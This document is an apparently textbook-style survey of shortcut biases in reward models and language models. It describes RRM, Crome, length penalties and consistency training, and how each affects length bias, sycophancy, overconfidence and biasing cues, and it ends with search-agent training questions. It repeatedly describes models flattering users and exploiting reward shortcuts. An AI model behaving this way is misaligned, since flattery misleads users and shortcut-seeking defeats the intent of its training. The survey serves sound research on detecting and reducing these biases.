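Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Both uses favour the highest-scoring answers, so a feature that the reward model uses as a shortcut can become much more common in the final answers than it was in the data.

In an invented set of 100 comparisons, each pair has one longer answer and one that flatters the user, and sometimes the same answer does both. Neither length nor flattery should decide the choice. People chose the longer answer 60 times and the flattering answer 70 times.

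| Chosen answer | Comparisons | Weight to balance length | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and flattering | 42 | 0.83 | 35 |
| Longer, not flattering | 18 | 0.83 | 15 |
| Shorter and flattering | 28 | 1.25 | 35 |
| Shorter, not flattering | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |

After weighting, the longer answer wins half the time, but the flattering answer still wins 70% of the time. As in UrbanCars, balancing one shortcut also stops it from offsetting the other. When the shorter answer is the flattering one, it wins 28 of 46 comparisons (61%) before weighting and 70% afterwards.

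Even the preference for length doesn't disappear completely. People read the answers before choosing, so the text causes the label, as in the Amazon reviews that Schrouff and colleagues studied. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the comparisons, and people choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. The longer answer again wins 60% overall. With the same weights, the two rates become 86% and 78%. Length alone no longer predicts the choice, but the rates still differ, so the best reward model for the balanced data would still favour the longer of two equally good answers.

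Real preference data has a similar imbalance. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (*RRM*, 2024) examined 700,000 comparisons from eight collections and found that the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of them. Other biases may be impossible to label from the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes one that comes from changes in the rater's state.

### Pairing prompts with answers to other prompts

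RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, works without a list of shortcuts. It assumes that every shortcut, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, makes an answer more likely to win regardless of the question.

The method takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and adds the two answers from each of two other, randomly drawn comparisons. That makes six answers, which yield 14 new comparisons for the prompt:

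- In eight of them, only one answer was written for this prompt. That answer wins, even if people rejected it in the original comparison.
- In the other six, neither answer was written for this prompt, and the label is a tie.

In the first eight, half the winners and half the losers are originally chosen answers and the rest are originally rejected ones, so on average the longer answer wins half the time. If it wins 60% of the original comparisons, it wins only (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9 ≈ 51% of all comparisons with a winner. The same calculation applies to artefacts that nobody has thought of. Most of the new comparisons were too easy, so Liu and colleagues took a random half and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million comparisons, including the originals.

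They claim that this training removes the influence of such artefacts on the preference. That seems too strong, because the original comparisons are still in the data. A flexible model could learn to pick the on-topic answer when only one is on topic, and the longer answer when both are. The method should also do little about a preference for answers that agree with the user's opinion, because agreement depends on the prompt. An answer that agrees with one user usually doesn't address another user's opinion.

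Accuracy on Reward-Bench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard conversations and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and coding.

They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers and to fine-tune a language model. ODIN, an earlier method, targets one named bias by separating the reward for length from the reward for quality. The win rates are against answers from GPT-4.

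| Use | Reward model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| | RRM | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| | ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| | RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

RRM shortened the answers almost as much as ODIN without being told about length, and had higher win rates. (On a second benchmark, ODIN was slightly ahead, with 8.39 against 8.31 out of 10.)

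Liu and colleagues also tested RRM with a planted artefact. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers before training. They then added the same phrase to some of a language model's answers and used each reward model to select the best answer. The ordinary reward model selected answers with the phrase more often than RRM did. RRM therefore reduced two biases without either being specified in advance, though both were of the kind the method assumes. The experiments did not measure flattery or overconfidence, so they don't show whether RRM reduces or increases those biases.

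### Specifying what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts methods like RRM, which weaken the influence of irrelevant attributes, with methods that strengthen the influence of intended ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method of the second kind. In Crome, a language model first lists the qualities that should decide between answers, such as accuracy and relevance. This list supplies the kind of outside information that, by the impossibility argument, every method requires.

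The language model then rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. For example, if an answer gives the right dates in bullet points, the model writes a degraded version with wrong dates but the same bullet points, and the original is labeled as better. Both versions have bullet points, so the bullet points can't explain the label. For a weaker answer, the model writes an improved version, which is labeled as better than the original.

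Rewriting rarely changes only one thing, though. A more complete answer is usually longer too. Crome therefore also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. The reward model should learn that extra length has no value when neither answer addresses the question.

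Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM using three language models and two types of reward model. Crome had higher average accuracy on RewardBench in all six combinations, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Its advantage was largest on safety (6.5 to 12.4 points). It did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations and on hard conversations in three.

They also tested whether accuracy held up under 23 kinds of changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome had not been trained on any of these. When Gemini 2.0 Flash did the rewriting, Crome beat the other two methods on 21 of the 23. The next table shows the results when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did the rewriting.

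| Reward model | Accuracy, original comparisons | Accuracy, altered comparisons | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.85 |
| Crome | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.25 |

Both methods reduced sensitivity to changes that weren't in the training data, but all three reward models still lost over 17 points. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on the altered comparisons was also present on the original ones. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that training on rewritten answers can recover the qualities that matter even when there are many irrelevant features. But the proof assumes that the rewrites are ideal and that irrelevant features don't change when a quality changes. The example of completeness and length violates the second assumption.

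A language model that judges quality can also introduce its own biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to choices made by Gemma, Google's open language model, under a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them). The reward model scored answers on a list of criteria, and it still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Penalising that weight made three language models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on types of text left out of training. The bias was visible and easy to correct only because one of the criteria measured sycophancy.

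### Side effects of correcting length

Correcting a known bias can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model scored an incorrect answer, a correct answer of normal length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data that developers had curated to remove this preference, ranked the incorrect answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was wordy. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curation.

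The same reward models still had biases that the curation had not removed. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal features. Sycophancy was harder to reduce this way, probably because it depends on how the answer relates to the prompt.

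Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report that correcting one bias can worsen another. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and a penalty on length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in }y}{100}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, training did not change the model's confidence or accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

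A simple approximation suggests why. Such training usually includes a term of strength $\beta$ that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward changes by a small amount $\Delta r$, the average of any feature $\phi$ of the answers changes by about $\text{Cov}(\phi,\Delta r)/\beta$, where the covariance is over the model's answers to the same prompt. For a length penalty, this is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{100\,\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\phi,\text{length}).$$

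If the model's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, penalising length will make its answers sound more confident even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links the growth of sycophancy to the difference in reward between answers that agree with a mistaken user and answers that correct them.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret their result as pressure moving from one bias to another, and compare it to shortcuts in image models. Some of the loss of accuracy could have a simpler cause, such as too little room for a full answer. Their reward model also belongs to a family that Fein and colleagues had tested, so it may have penalised long answers even before Lamparth and colleagues added their own penalty. The experiment also doesn't directly test balancing, because it changed the reward rather than the training data.

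Their point about evaluation applies to both. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction worked, shifted the bias or overcorrected, because the language model's answers change after training. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. They recommend using the corrected reward to train the language model or select its answers, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

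### The same answer with and without a cue

Experiments on language models themselves give a more encouraging result. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds, "I think the answer is B." The suggestion is a biasing cue, which should not determine the answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to respond the same way with and without such cues:

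1. Ask the question without a suggestion and record the model's reasoning and answer.
2. Add a suggestion for a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

The method needs neither correct answers nor bias labels. Because the suggestion is random, it doesn't help predict the recorded response, much as adding watermarks at random to images of every class made watermarks useless for predicting the class on ImageNet. Someone still has to choose the cue and be able to remove it.

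Chua and colleagues trained against this one cue and tested the model on eight others, using different question sets. For most cues, the table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model received the same amount of extra training on its own responses, but without cues.

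| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
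| Good bets always win in the examples, but not in the question | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Prompt contains an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers is reversed | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training against one named bias reduced seven of the other eight by more than the control did, and increased none of them. The effect of answer order barely changed. The average fell by 16 points, but about five of those points also appeared in the control, so they can't be due to the cues.

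The main experiment, which used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, reduced the other biases by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. The training did not make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of the question itself. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model seems to have learned to ignore some text that it should have used.

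*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sycophancy training on newer models. The table shows how often the models avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and their accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided suggestion, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
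| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The gains were around ten points or more for the Gemma models and about three for Gemini, which had less room to improve. This test used the same type of cue as the training, so it doesn't show whether other biases fell in newer models. It does show that the recorded responses should come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. They also point out that the method assumes good behaviour on the unaltered prompt, so a model that is wrong without the cue will learn to be wrong with it too.

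### Why the results differ from those on images

In UrbanCars, removing one shortcut widened the gap for the other, while consistency training reduced most biases it hadn't targeted. Differences in the training data probably explain much of this. The unlabelled shortcut in UrbanCars still predicted the class, but none of the eight other cues in consistency training helped to predict the recorded response.

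The tests also differ. Chua and colleagues tested one cue at a time, so the model could not lose the help of a second cue, as it can in UrbanCars.

GPT-3.5 could also already answer many of the questions, whereas the image networks had to learn to recognise cars from the biased data. GPT-3.5 mainly had to learn to ignore text that points to an option, which also helps against most of the other cues. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training did little against answer order because that cue involves no text the model could ignore.

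A more direct comparison would be to train a model not to follow suggested answers while a second cue, such as a black square, marks the recorded answer 95% of the time. If the model then relied more on the squares, the difference would come mainly from the training data, not the kind of model. The length-penalty experiments are closer to UrbanCars in this respect, because training still rewards any other feature that raises the score.

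### Search tasks without an easy route

Some language models work as search agents, which look up information over many steps before answering. Their training questions may contain many clues so that the agent has to search thoroughly, but a single clue may be enough to find the answer. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, build questions to avoid four such risks that they specified beforehand:

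| Shortcut risk | How it makes the search easier | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | One page confirms several clues | Take facts from different sources, or derive new ones by combining them |
| A clue that is too specific | One clue leaves only a few possible answers | Choose facts that identify the answer only in combination |
| Exposed names and numbers | The agent can search for them directly | Leave out names and replace exact values with descriptions |
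| Prior knowledge | The model names the answer before finding evidence | Choose obscure subjects and revise questions after a trial search |

For example, "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". The difficulty of a question depends on its easiest route, whatever route its designers intended. Let $P$ be any set of clues that identifies the answer. Deng and colleagues prove that an agent without prior knowledge needs at least

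$$\min_{P}\max\{M(P),D(P)\}$$

searches, where $M(P)$ is the smallest number of searches that could confirm the clues in $P$, and $D(P)$ is the length of the longest unavoidable chain in which each search needs a result from the one before. If one search can confirm a single identifying clue, this minimum is 1, however many other clues the question contains.

An agent may search for longer than a question requires. On OpenSeeker, an existing set of training questions, successful agents made 50.2 searches on average, but the answer first appeared after only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of the successful attempts, the model named the answer before finding it. Deng and colleagues therefore test each draft question on a strong agent and revise the question if the agent solves it with too little searching. This can expose shortcuts outside the four named types if they shorten the search.

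Fine-tuning on successful searches for these questions raised the average score on four search benchmarks from 67.8% to 82.0% for a 35-billion-parameter model, from 62.5% to 74.3% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 56.2% to 72.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Some of these gains came from better handling of long search histories, but without it, training still improved results by 5.3 to 25.8 points on the two benchmarks tested.

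The searches came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the smaller models could also have improved by imitating it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't make a fully controlled comparison with other search agents, because most developers don't disclose enough about their training data. Isolating the effect of removing shortcuts would require training the same model on DeepSeek's searches for otherwise similar questions that still contain shortcuts.
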